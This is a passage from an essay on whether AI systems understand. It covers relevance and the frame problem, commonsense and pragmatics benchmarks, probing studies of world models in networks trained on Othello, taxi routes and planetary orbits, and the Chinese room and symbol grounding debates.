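Fast searching doesn't remove the difficulty of picking out what matters. A search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but someone first has to realise that those are the things to look for. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, so a robot need not be perfect. That lowers the standard for robots, but it does not explain how people pick out what matters as often as they do.

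### What carries over to trained networks

The technical frame problem mostly does not apply to neural networks, since nobody gives them a list of logical rules about painting and moving. The regress also seems less of a problem. It arises when each judgement of relevance needs another rule to guide it, but a transformer calculates its attention scores from learned weights and needs no further rule to select them. This is closer to Dreyfus's view that people use skill to judge what is relevant. He and his brother suggested that neural networks might show that intelligent behaviour does not require a theory of the world.

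The brothers also worried about how networks generalise. A trained network should treat new inputs as it treated earlier ones of the same type, but "the same type" can be understood in more than one way. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. People usually agree on which continuation is reasonable. Designers can build a network that generalises only in ways they approve of, but then it has their common sense about one context and may fail in another. The brothers concluded that a network might need a brain-like structure, human needs and emotions, and a body that can be hurt.

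Language models have made that conclusion less convincing, because they learn from an enormous amount of text by people who already share a sense of what is reasonable. To describe this, Durt borrows Edmund Husserl's term "lifeworld", meaning the world as people experience it in everyday life, and extends it to include language, customs and common sense. In his view, an AI system can act sensibly in the lifeworld without understanding it as people do. A self-driving car, for example, has to respond correctly to a stop sign, but it may recognise it in a very different way from a human driver.

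Networks do not always keep track of what matters. *ProRAC* (2025) found that language models' errors in reasoning about actions resembled three old problems in AI: identifying what an action leaves unchanged (the frame problem), what indirect effects it has, such as the spoon moving with the cup, and what conditions it requires, such as the cup not being glued to the shelf. One model, DeepSeek-V3, still did well on all three sets of test problems. Similar errors may also have different causes. A rule-based program may lack a rule, whereas a language model may fail to apply a fact it has encountered many times.

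### Pronoun puzzles

In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test of everyday knowledge in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about how objects fit into containers to tell what "it" refers to. Levesque and colleagues hoped that word statistics would not be enough for a program to solve such puzzles.

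At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019, a language model with extra training on similar puzzles scored about 90% on the standard set of 273. Few people concluded that machines had acquired common sense, partly because the puzzles had turned out to be easier than expected. Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found that 13.5% of them could be solved through word associations. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees, so a program could choose the roof on that basis alone. Many of the puzzles had also been online for years and could have ended up in training data.

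Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues responded with *WinoGrande*, about 44,000 new puzzles filtered to remove many of the easy associations. The best model at first scored 79%, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. These scores make it hard to argue that a system must have packed a suitcase to solve puzzles about packing one. We can't tell from the scores whether a model reasons about sizes or relies on subtler associations that the filter missed.

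### Irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple also tested whether models can ignore information that doesn't affect the answer. They added a clause of this kind to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini, a small model, scored about 66 percentage points lower than on the original type of problem. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to work through problems at length, scored about 17 points lower and still got 77% right.

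The models seem to have learned that the numbers in a school problem are there to be used. Children learn this too. In a French study from around 1980, teachers told pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers to give an age. The Apple researchers did not test people on their problems, so their results show a weakness in the models but not how the models compare with pupils.

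Meghana Rajeev and colleagues tested newer reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025). They used a program to search for irrelevant sentences that would cause mistakes in mathematics problems, then tried those sentences on the models. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Ordinary irrelevant remarks would probably do less harm, because the researchers had searched for ones that cause mistakes. Models have since improved a great deal at mathematics, and neither study shows how much irrelevant remarks affect current ones.

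### Implied meaning

People often communicate things without saying them. If one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and another answers "I wore gloves", the second person means no. Laura Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 such exchanges in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, first published in 2022. People chose the intended meaning about 86% of the time on average. GPT-4, which the researchers added later, scored about 82% when asked directly. It scored about the same as people when it had examples and wrote out its reasoning.

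*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider range of social tasks. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding hints and irony, but worse at recognising social blunders. In a typical story, a visitor calls some curtains horrible, unaware that her friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story did not give enough information. When asked instead which was more likely, it usually chose correctly. It had apparently made the right inference but avoided a definite answer. A low score can therefore reflect a different interpretation of what the questioner wants, which also depends on context.

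These tests all put the necessary information into a short text. In real conversations, much of what determines a speaker's meaning may never be written down. The same "I wore gloves" means something different when a gardener says it while showing a friend her clean hands.

### What stays outside the input

The simplest kind of gap is a missing fact, which a model can request or look up only if it detects that the fact is missing. Tests with short, complete stories reveal little about whether a model can detect such gaps, because the stories already contain every fact it needs.

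In most current systems, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so the model does not retain earlier conversations by itself. Developers work around this by saving notes or earlier conversations and putting some of them back into the input. This works well for facts, such as a user's allergy to nuts, but a person or program has to choose which notes to save and which to bring back. If the user asks for a birthday cake recipe, a search for "birthday" may miss the note about nuts. This is a practical version of the problem with the bananas and the mandolins, and even a model that can search its own notes still has to identify allergies as something to search for.

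Saved notes also differ from the know-how that Dreyfus and his brother described. A nurse who has worked on a ward for ten years has probably forgotten most of her patients, but the experience has changed what she notices. Developers can produce a similar effect by training a model further on records of its work. But this training usually happens in separate rounds, and the records contain only what somebody chose to keep.

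The remaining difference is that people have something at stake. They can be hurt, embarrassed or bereaved, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that such needs and vulnerabilities give human intelligence its direction. A parent who enters a kitchen for a glass of water still notices a child reaching for a hot pan. A language model has no body or child to protect, but its user can give it a purpose, and it can learn from training that people care about burns. It may well mention the pan when someone shows it the scene and asks only about the water.

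Whether that is enough depends on why the stakes matter. If they matter because they help people select relevant facts, training might supply a substitute, and researchers can test for it by omitting important facts from their questions. An obstetrician who will never give birth can still know which danger signs to look for in labour. But if caring about the outcome is part of understanding, selecting facts better would not make up for its absence. The definition of understanding as a grasp that extends to new cases does not require caring, and Dreyfus's arguments about relevance do not show that understanding requires it.

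## Whether accurate prediction implies a model of the world

A network's training depends only on its prediction errors, so it doesn't require the network to form an account of the things it predicts. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call such a network's output "naked predictions" because the numbers come without any description of what exists. They imagine that Newton could not work out the law of gravity himself but had a learning program and plenty of astronomical data. If he compared the program's internal states for different planets and moons, they think he would be unlikely to find the inverse-square law, by which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He would more likely find numerical relationships so complex that they filled hundreds of printed pages and only the program could use them.

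Hooker and Hooker then ask what we should say if a Martian, or one day a robot, claimed to be comfortable with those hundreds of pages. It might have an intelligible model that we can't understand. Or "intelligible" might only mean convenient for creatures with our perception and habits. They leave this open. They also consider practical reasons for preferring models that people can read. For example, physicists who know what force holds our solar system together can apply that knowledge to other solar systems. But a defender of naked prediction can reply that a program with enough data would predict those systems just as well. In the end, Hooker and Hooker defend readable models mainly because people value knowing what the world is like.

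The thought experiment assumes that the pages contain a version of gravity, but they might contain only rules of thumb that happen to work for the planets in the data. The program has a world model only if it internally represents the states of some part of the world and the rules by which they change. To find out when learning to predict produces a world model, researchers have trained networks on small worlds whose rules they know exactly.

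### A board the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each player places discs of one colour, and every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter much of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, with one token for each square. They never gave it the board, the colours or the rules, but it learned to continue games with moves that were nearly always legal.

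Li and colleagues then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained small models, called probes, to predict what was on each square from the network's internal states, and the probes succeeded. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to discovering that a listener who has only heard the moves keeps a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the current game. When Li and colleagues altered the internal states to match a different board, the network's moves changed accordingly, at least in some situations. This is evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose its moves.

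The first probes had to be fairly complex. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a simple probe for black fails. Simple probes worked once the researchers labelled the discs as "mine" or "yours". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

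According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), research suggests that the original network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics" instead of one coherent procedure. Both descriptions could be right, since many local rules could together keep track of a board.

### Directions through Manhattan

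In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues doubt that a program's legal moves are strong evidence that it has a model of the game. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

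Researchers trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network trained on shortest routes, another on slightly altered shortest routes, and a third on random routes. Nearly 100% of the next turns the networks predicted were legal. For pairs of places not in the training data, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

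The researchers used two more tests. The first checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as it should if its map is coherent. The second checks whether it accepts different continuations after routes that lead to different places. The network trained on random routes did almost perfectly on the second test but scored only 0.50 out of 1 on the first. The other two did badly on both. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions. It included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

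The researchers also tested detours by replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal turn 1% of the time. The share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. They found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on artificially generated games handled forced moves well but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and found a good map. They could identify the taxi's intersection from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed this state to put the taxi, in effect, at a different intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network's next move suited the new location more than half the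 time.

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to the network losing track of the taxi's location. The network represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small part of its internal space, so the directions overlap, as in superposition. The signal for the current intersection weakens when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but illegal at the taxi's actual location. This may also explain why random errors did less damage to the map, since the network's mistakes are turns that would be legal at another intersection.

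When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a hard detour test, however, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so the map was not enough for reliable navigation. In the networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, the researchers could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections, although those networks had also given almost entirely valid directions. Networks could therefore predict accurately on familiar routes with either a good or a poor internal map.

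### What a network learns next

Scientists apply a model of the world to problems beyond the one that led them to it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests how trained networks learn new tasks. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some of those rules over others. A network that has a model of the Othello board should favour rules that depend on the board. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, though it examines a network's answers after further training rather than its internal states.

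One of their examples is a walker on a line who starts at position 1 and can move right, move left or stay. Suppose a few training examples label position 2 as 0 and position 3 as 1. One learner bases its answers on the position. Another answers 1 only if the walker has moved right twice in a row, a rule that may also fit the training examples. The table gives both learners' answers for four inputs.

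| Moves | Position | Learner that uses position | Learner that looks for two rights in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| right, stay, right | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first measure is how often a learner gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state:

R = P(same answer | same state).

Two pairs of inputs share a position. The second learner gives the same answer for the first pair but not for the other, so its R is 0.5. The second measure is how often a learner gives different answers to inputs in different states:

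D = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

Four pairs have different positions, and the second learner gives the same answer for two of them, so its D is also 0.5. The first learner scores 1 on both measures. Both are necessary because a learner that always answered 0 would have an R of 1 but a D of 0. The actual test averages over many small sets of examples with randomly chosen labels. Because two states will sometimes get the same label by chance, Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that a perfect learner scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

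Their Othello transformer predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D. It tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to write out the full board, the result was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, which also had a good map. The grouping limited further errors when the network mistook its location, since a turn that was legal at the mistaken intersection was often legal at the real one.

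A network can score low on these measures and still have learned something about the board from predicting moves that helps with a different task. A transformer trained on Othello moves had about the same R as one without that training, and a lower D. But when both learned to identify which colour had more discs, the one trained on moves reached 96% accuracy and the other only 75%.

### Five false laws of gravity

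In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict planets' orbits would also develop a bias towards Newton's laws. Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for tides and falling objects.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planet positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets. The network predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, meaning its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had repeated the planet's last position.

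In Newton's physics, a system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine what happens next. Because these quantities vary continuously, two systems almost never share exactly the same state. The researchers therefore compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. They trained the network further on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the state, and checked whether the network gave similar answers where the oracle did. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

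They also trained it to predict the gravitational force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to describe the predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

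where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). For another, it returned F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Five samples produced five different formulas, three of which did not include distance at all. When the oracle made the predictions, the search found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the network lacked the necessary information. The force on a light planet depends on its mass, but its positions reveal very little about that mass because it follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. They therefore included two true forces from each system they tested, which is enough to fix the scale if the learner knows how force changes with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other. The resulting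 force law was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also false.

The experiment is good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law to the new task, but the strange formulas are weaker evidence that it contained five laws of its own. A search program has to return some formula, and when the predictions contain large errors, it may fit the errors of each sample with a different one.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave three language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 out of 450 moments, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining moments were poor. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, so the difficulty was probably recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

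### Seven thousand unrelated places

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the network's design, starting with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had measured positions in astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the sun). They divided the range from −50 to 50 into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 units wide, and gave every bin its own token. Each token started as a random list of 768 numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the range. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

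Liu and colleagues checked how well it had done so by looking for a direction in the space of those lists along which the bins lined up with their true positions. The best one had an R² of about 0.86. For positions spread evenly from −50 to 50, that leaves a typical error of about 11 units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Points that form a circle in real space turned into four blurred clouds. Computing gravity from such a map would be difficult, since gravity depends on distance. The information about position was still present but hidden, because each bin had its own token, and Liu and colleagues concede that a better map might exist in a form their method could not detect.

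The rounding did remove some information, however. If the Earth repeated one week's movement exactly during the next week, it would end up about 0.0145 units from its true position, which is about the width of one bin. The sun's pull causes this difference. For a planet ten times as far from the sun, the difference is a hundred times smaller, so rounding usually hides it when only three successive positions are compared. A long series of positions can still reveal the shape of the orbit.

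To find out what a better map would require, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on simple waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Halving the number of bins therefore divides the unexplained share by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. But very wide bins make predictions imprecise. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it has a map of space from the start.

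Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found out why by testing it on simulated orbits. The network predicted the next position well, but when it continued from its own predictions, the errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Bins limit this problem because the output is always one of a fixed set of positions.

The remedy was to add small random errors to the past positions during training but leave the correct answer unchanged, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. Moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.1, for orbits with an average radius between 0.5 and 2) worked best. With this change, networks that received ordinary numbers predicted better than networks with bins for every amount of training data tested.

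### Two positions or a hundred

Better predictions still did not lead the network to Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten its memory. If r₀ is a planet's previous position, r₁ its current one and Δt the time between them, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ − GM Δt² r₁/|r₁|³.

The first two terms repeat the last movement, and the third adds the sun's pull, scaled by GM. For example, let GM be 1 and Δt be 0.2, and suppose a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0). Repeating that movement would take it to (1.02, 0.20). The pull changes the first coordinate by −0.04, which puts the planet at (0.98, 0.20), the correct position on the circle. A network that receives only two positions cannot trace out the orbit, so it has to learn something equivalent to the pull.

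The researchers compared a network that could use two past positions with one that could use 100. They probed each network for the force and for the numbers that describe the ellipse, such as its length and width. The table gives the approximate R² for the best layer of each network.

| Positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the short memory had apparently learned Newton's solution, and the one with the long memory Kepler's. The long-memory network predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing between them by accuracy alone would have favored the network that represented the force less precisely.

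But Liu and colleagues used an easier problem than the original, with a single planet, a single time interval and a sun whose mass never changed. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the mass of the star varied, so a network would have needed at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly the star pulled and predict the next position. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the full inductive bias probe. Their diagnosis is plausible, but they have not shown that the same changes would have fixed the original network.

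### Who supplied the assumptions

These experiments support part of the complaint about turning the world into numbers. The choice of tokens hid which places were close together, and even training on 20 billion tokens did not fully correct this. Ordinary coordinates, which are also numbers, solved the problem, so the harm came from a particular encoding that people who understood the problem could replace.

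That qualification matters because each repair relied on something people already knew. The coordinates built in the assumption that space is continuous. The noise trained the network to handle errors the researchers had seen it make. The two-position memory came from the form of Newton's equations, in which the immediate past is enough to predict the next position. None of these assumptions states the inverse-square law, so the network with the short memory did learn something nobody had written into it. But a researcher who did not know the law would have had no obvious reason to choose a two-position memory, especially since a longer one gave better predictions.

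In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and supplied physical knowledge in other ways. They trained one version of the network to also output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The network did not use these outputs when forecasting, but the extra training reduced its average squared error over 128 steps from 1.08 to 0.14, though the unmodified network's results varied greatly between training runs. A version given information about the bodies' relative positions and movements reduced the error further, to 0.06. Once again, however, the most accurate forecaster was not the version that best learned Newtonian forces.

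Some physical regularities can emerge with less help. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a network trained on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. Its internal states contained frequencies inversely proportional to the orbit's size raised to the power 1.4991. This is almost exactly the exponent of 1.5 in Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to the size of its orbit. However, the researchers had supplied the velocities and knew which law to look for.

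People also start with assumptions. Newton had Kepler's ellipses, Galileo's work on falling objects and the idea that one law might cover both. The orbit network failed to find Newton's law from a series of positions alone, which is a different task from the one Newton completed.

### Without Newton's variables

Liu and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and they call the long-memory network a curve-fitter. But an ellipse with the sun at one focus is also a model, and Freeborn treats Kepler's discovery of it as a real gain in understanding. Earlier tables matched dates with positions in the sky, whereas Kepler could derive those positions from a few numbers that describe an orbit in space. If the long-memory network makes its predictions from such numbers, it has some systematic understanding of orbits in Freeborn's sense. The probes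 found the numbers in the network but could not establish that it used them.

A search for Newton's variables can therefore miss other ways of understanding orbital motion. The measures R and D partly avoid this problem because they depend only on which inputs share a state. A network that records Othello discs as "mine" and "yours" can score as well as one that records them as black and white. The orbit version of the test is less neutral because its tasks were simple functions of positions, velocities and masses. A network that represented orbits as ellipses might have had much of the same information in a form that made those functions complicated.

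Poor performance on new cases is harder to dismiss. An ellipse describes the path of an undisturbed planet, but not that of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round. Newton's law covers both. Someone who can predict only the undisturbed orbit understands less about motion under gravity, whichever concepts they use. The robot with its hundreds of pages should face the same test. If the pages also worked for spacecraft and tides, and did not grow with every new planet as a memorised table would, it would be hard to deny that the robot had a model of gravity, even if nobody could read it.

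Christou and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They trained each network further on 25 examples of the force for each orbit, then scored how closely the direction of its predicted forces matched the true direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Their best version averaged 0.54 on the remaining points of those orbits, though they tested only one training run of it. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, it averaged 0.41. A heavier star pulls harder, but the pull still points straight at the star, as it had in every example. A network that had learned, in any terms, that the force points at the star would have scored close to 1 both times.

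## What connects a model's internal states to real things

The equation for the decaying barium also describes a cup of coffee cooling in a room, if N stands for the difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's. Nothing in the equation determines whether it is about nuclei or coffee. The student makes it about the barium by connecting N to the sample, which is why Freeborn requires a stable connection between a model and its target. In the same way, a trained network's internal state may follow a pattern in the data perfectly without being about anything outside the data.

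In philosophy, a state's content is what the state is about, and intentionality is the property of being about something. Grounding is whatever gives a state its content. A printed map of Paris is about Paris because people made it to represent Paris and read it that way, and a chatbot's sentences are about things in at least this sense. The dispute is over whether anything in the chatbot would still be about Paris if nobody interpreted it.

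### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't mention it, because the program had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers thought these programs literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle called this view "strong AI" and argued against it.

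Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more sheets, and the rules specify which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by shape. The sheets contain stories and questions, though he does not know this, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands. Someone who saw only his answers could not tell that he understood the English but not the Chinese.

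The argument has four steps:

1. A computer runs a program by manipulating symbols according to their shapes, not their meanings.
2. A person could run the same program by hand and give the same answers.
3. That person would not understand Chinese.
4. If running the program does not make that person understand Chinese, it does not make anything else understand Chinese either.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good its answers are. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered people to be machines of a kind. He thought it an empirical question whether something made of different materials could understand. But he argued that it would need the same power to produce understanding that brains have, which a program alone does not provide.

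The argument also applies to modern networks, because a person could do their arithmetic by hand. Searle discussed a similar case, in which a man simulates a Chinese speaker's neurons by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and needs roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one a second, a single token would take about 11,000 years. Step 3 still seems safe, since doing all that arithmetic would not teach anyone Chinese. But step 4 depends on an intuition about what else might be true of the process, and people have no reliable intuitions about that for a process this large.

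### The systems reply and the robot reply

Most critics dispute step 4. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and the sheets of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he did not understand Chinese, it could not either.

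That inference isn't valid in general, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A kidney can weigh 150 grams inside a man who weighs 80 kilograms. A defender of the systems reply can therefore hold that the man contains a second system, which understands Chinese although he does not. Searle considered this version too, and replied that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only which shapes follow which. He also thought that the only reason to credit the second system with understanding was that it gave good answers, and whether good answers are enough was the point in dispute. He has a point, but his own description of the Chinese part assumes that it understands nothing. The systems reply shows that Searle's argument is not a proof, but it doesn't establish that any system understands.

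The robot reply accepts more of Searle's argument. It proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to theories that words refer to things through causal chains. Searle answered that the reply's supporters had given up the claim that symbol manipulation is enough for understanding. He also thought the reply would fail because the man in the room could receive symbols from a camera and send out symbols that moved the robot's arms without knowing either fact or understanding any more than before.

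His first answer is right, but it only refutes the view that a program is sufficient by itself. His second repeats the assumption behind step 4, that if the man doesn't understand, neither does the whole robot. A nerve cell in the visual system also receives only pulses from other cells, with no information about what caused them, yet people still see hamburgers.

### A dictionary and an octopus

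In 1990, Stevan Harnad narrowed part of Searle's worry to what he called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything except other symbols. He imagined trying to learn Chinese, without knowing any other language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. Unlike Searle, Harnad thought engineers could solve the problem. He proposed connecting symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. Iconic representations preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, and categorical representations pick out the features that distinguish, say, horses from other animals. He expected neural networks to learn those features.

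Language models are neural networks, but they usually start from text, so the problem returned. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a tree, and Bender and Koller predicted that it would fail when asked, for example, how to build a catapult for coconuts.

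This prediction has not held up well for language models, which can give sensible instructions for unfamiliar devices. The octopus learned from only two people's messages, whereas the models train on the writing of millions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore strengthens the example by supposing that the islanders might never notice the switch. Even then, the messages seem to mean nothing to the octopus. The thought experiment now rests entirely on this intuition about meaning rather than on a prediction about performance.

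### What the state for "red" is about

Theories of content offer ways to test that intuition. Suppose a text-only language model has an internal state that becomes active when a passage is about red things. Earlier experiments suggest such states can have the right relations to one another. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. GPT-3 then did well at giving the numbers for other colour names. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that language models' representations of colour words partly match a standard map of how similar people find different colours.

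This match is not enough to make the state about red. Suppose a network puts red, orange and yellow in a row at equal distances. The same row fits those colours in reverse order, or the musical notes C, D and E. A richer set of relations rules out many alternatives, but some other collection of things will always fit. Agreement with other models doesn't remove this problem, as Landau and Keren argued about the Platonic hypothesis, so something else has to connect the structure to colours.

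On a causal account, a model's internal states connect to real things by depending reliably on them. Tomatoes turn red, people see them and write about them, and the text shapes the network's weights. This chain is indirect, but so are many of those behind human thoughts. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their thoughts about it depend on what others have said. A language model could be another link in such a chain.

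Causal connections are too common to explain representation on their own. Smoke carries information about fire, but it does not represent fire unless something uses it that way. The network's state depends on the colour of tomatoes, but also on the writers' habits and the letters in the word "red", and a causal account has to explain why the state is about the colour and not one of these. Fodor's problem about dogs and badly lit horses also arises here, because a causal connection alone does not make it a mistake when the state becomes active for an unripe strawberry.

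Functional accounts address this by appealing to history: a state is about whatever it was selected to carry information about. Evolution kept certain cells in the visual system because they responded to edges, so a response when no edge is there is an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training is also a form of selection, since it strengthens the states that help a network succeed. In text prediction, success usually means only getting the next token right, so it is doubtful whether this kind of training can make a state about tomatoes. They think it may be enough in some narrow cases, such as a network that tracks a game board to predict legal moves.

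Their main argument is about the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Human raters compare several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly. Developers usually ask the raters to prefer truthful answers. Suppose the answer "Unripe strawberries are red" gets a low score and "Unripe strawberries are green" a high one. The difference in scores depends on the actual color of unripe strawberries, not only on which words tend to occur together. If training preserves the state for "red" because it helps produce true answers, then on this account the state's function is to indicate red things, and it misrepresents an unripe strawberry if it becomes active for one.

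Cojocariu maintains in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that the grounding problem remains unsolved. One could object that a model trained on raters' judgments depends on the raters for its link to the world, and raters are sometimes wrong. For example, many people believe that the colour red enrages bulls, although the movement of the cape provokes them. If the raters believe this too, training will reward the false answer. The function of the model's internal state may then be more accurately described as helping to produce whatever raters accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that children also learn from mistaken adults, and their word "red" still refers to red. But a child can usually check a colour by looking, whereas a text-only model cannot.

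An inferential account requires no such check, because it holds that a state gets its content from its role in reasoning. The state for "red" should lead from "the scarf is scarlet" to "the scarf is red", and then to "the scarf is coloured", and it should rule out "the scarf is green all over". A text-only model can make all of these inferences. People blind from birth also learn them, and most philosophers would accept that they can talk about red.

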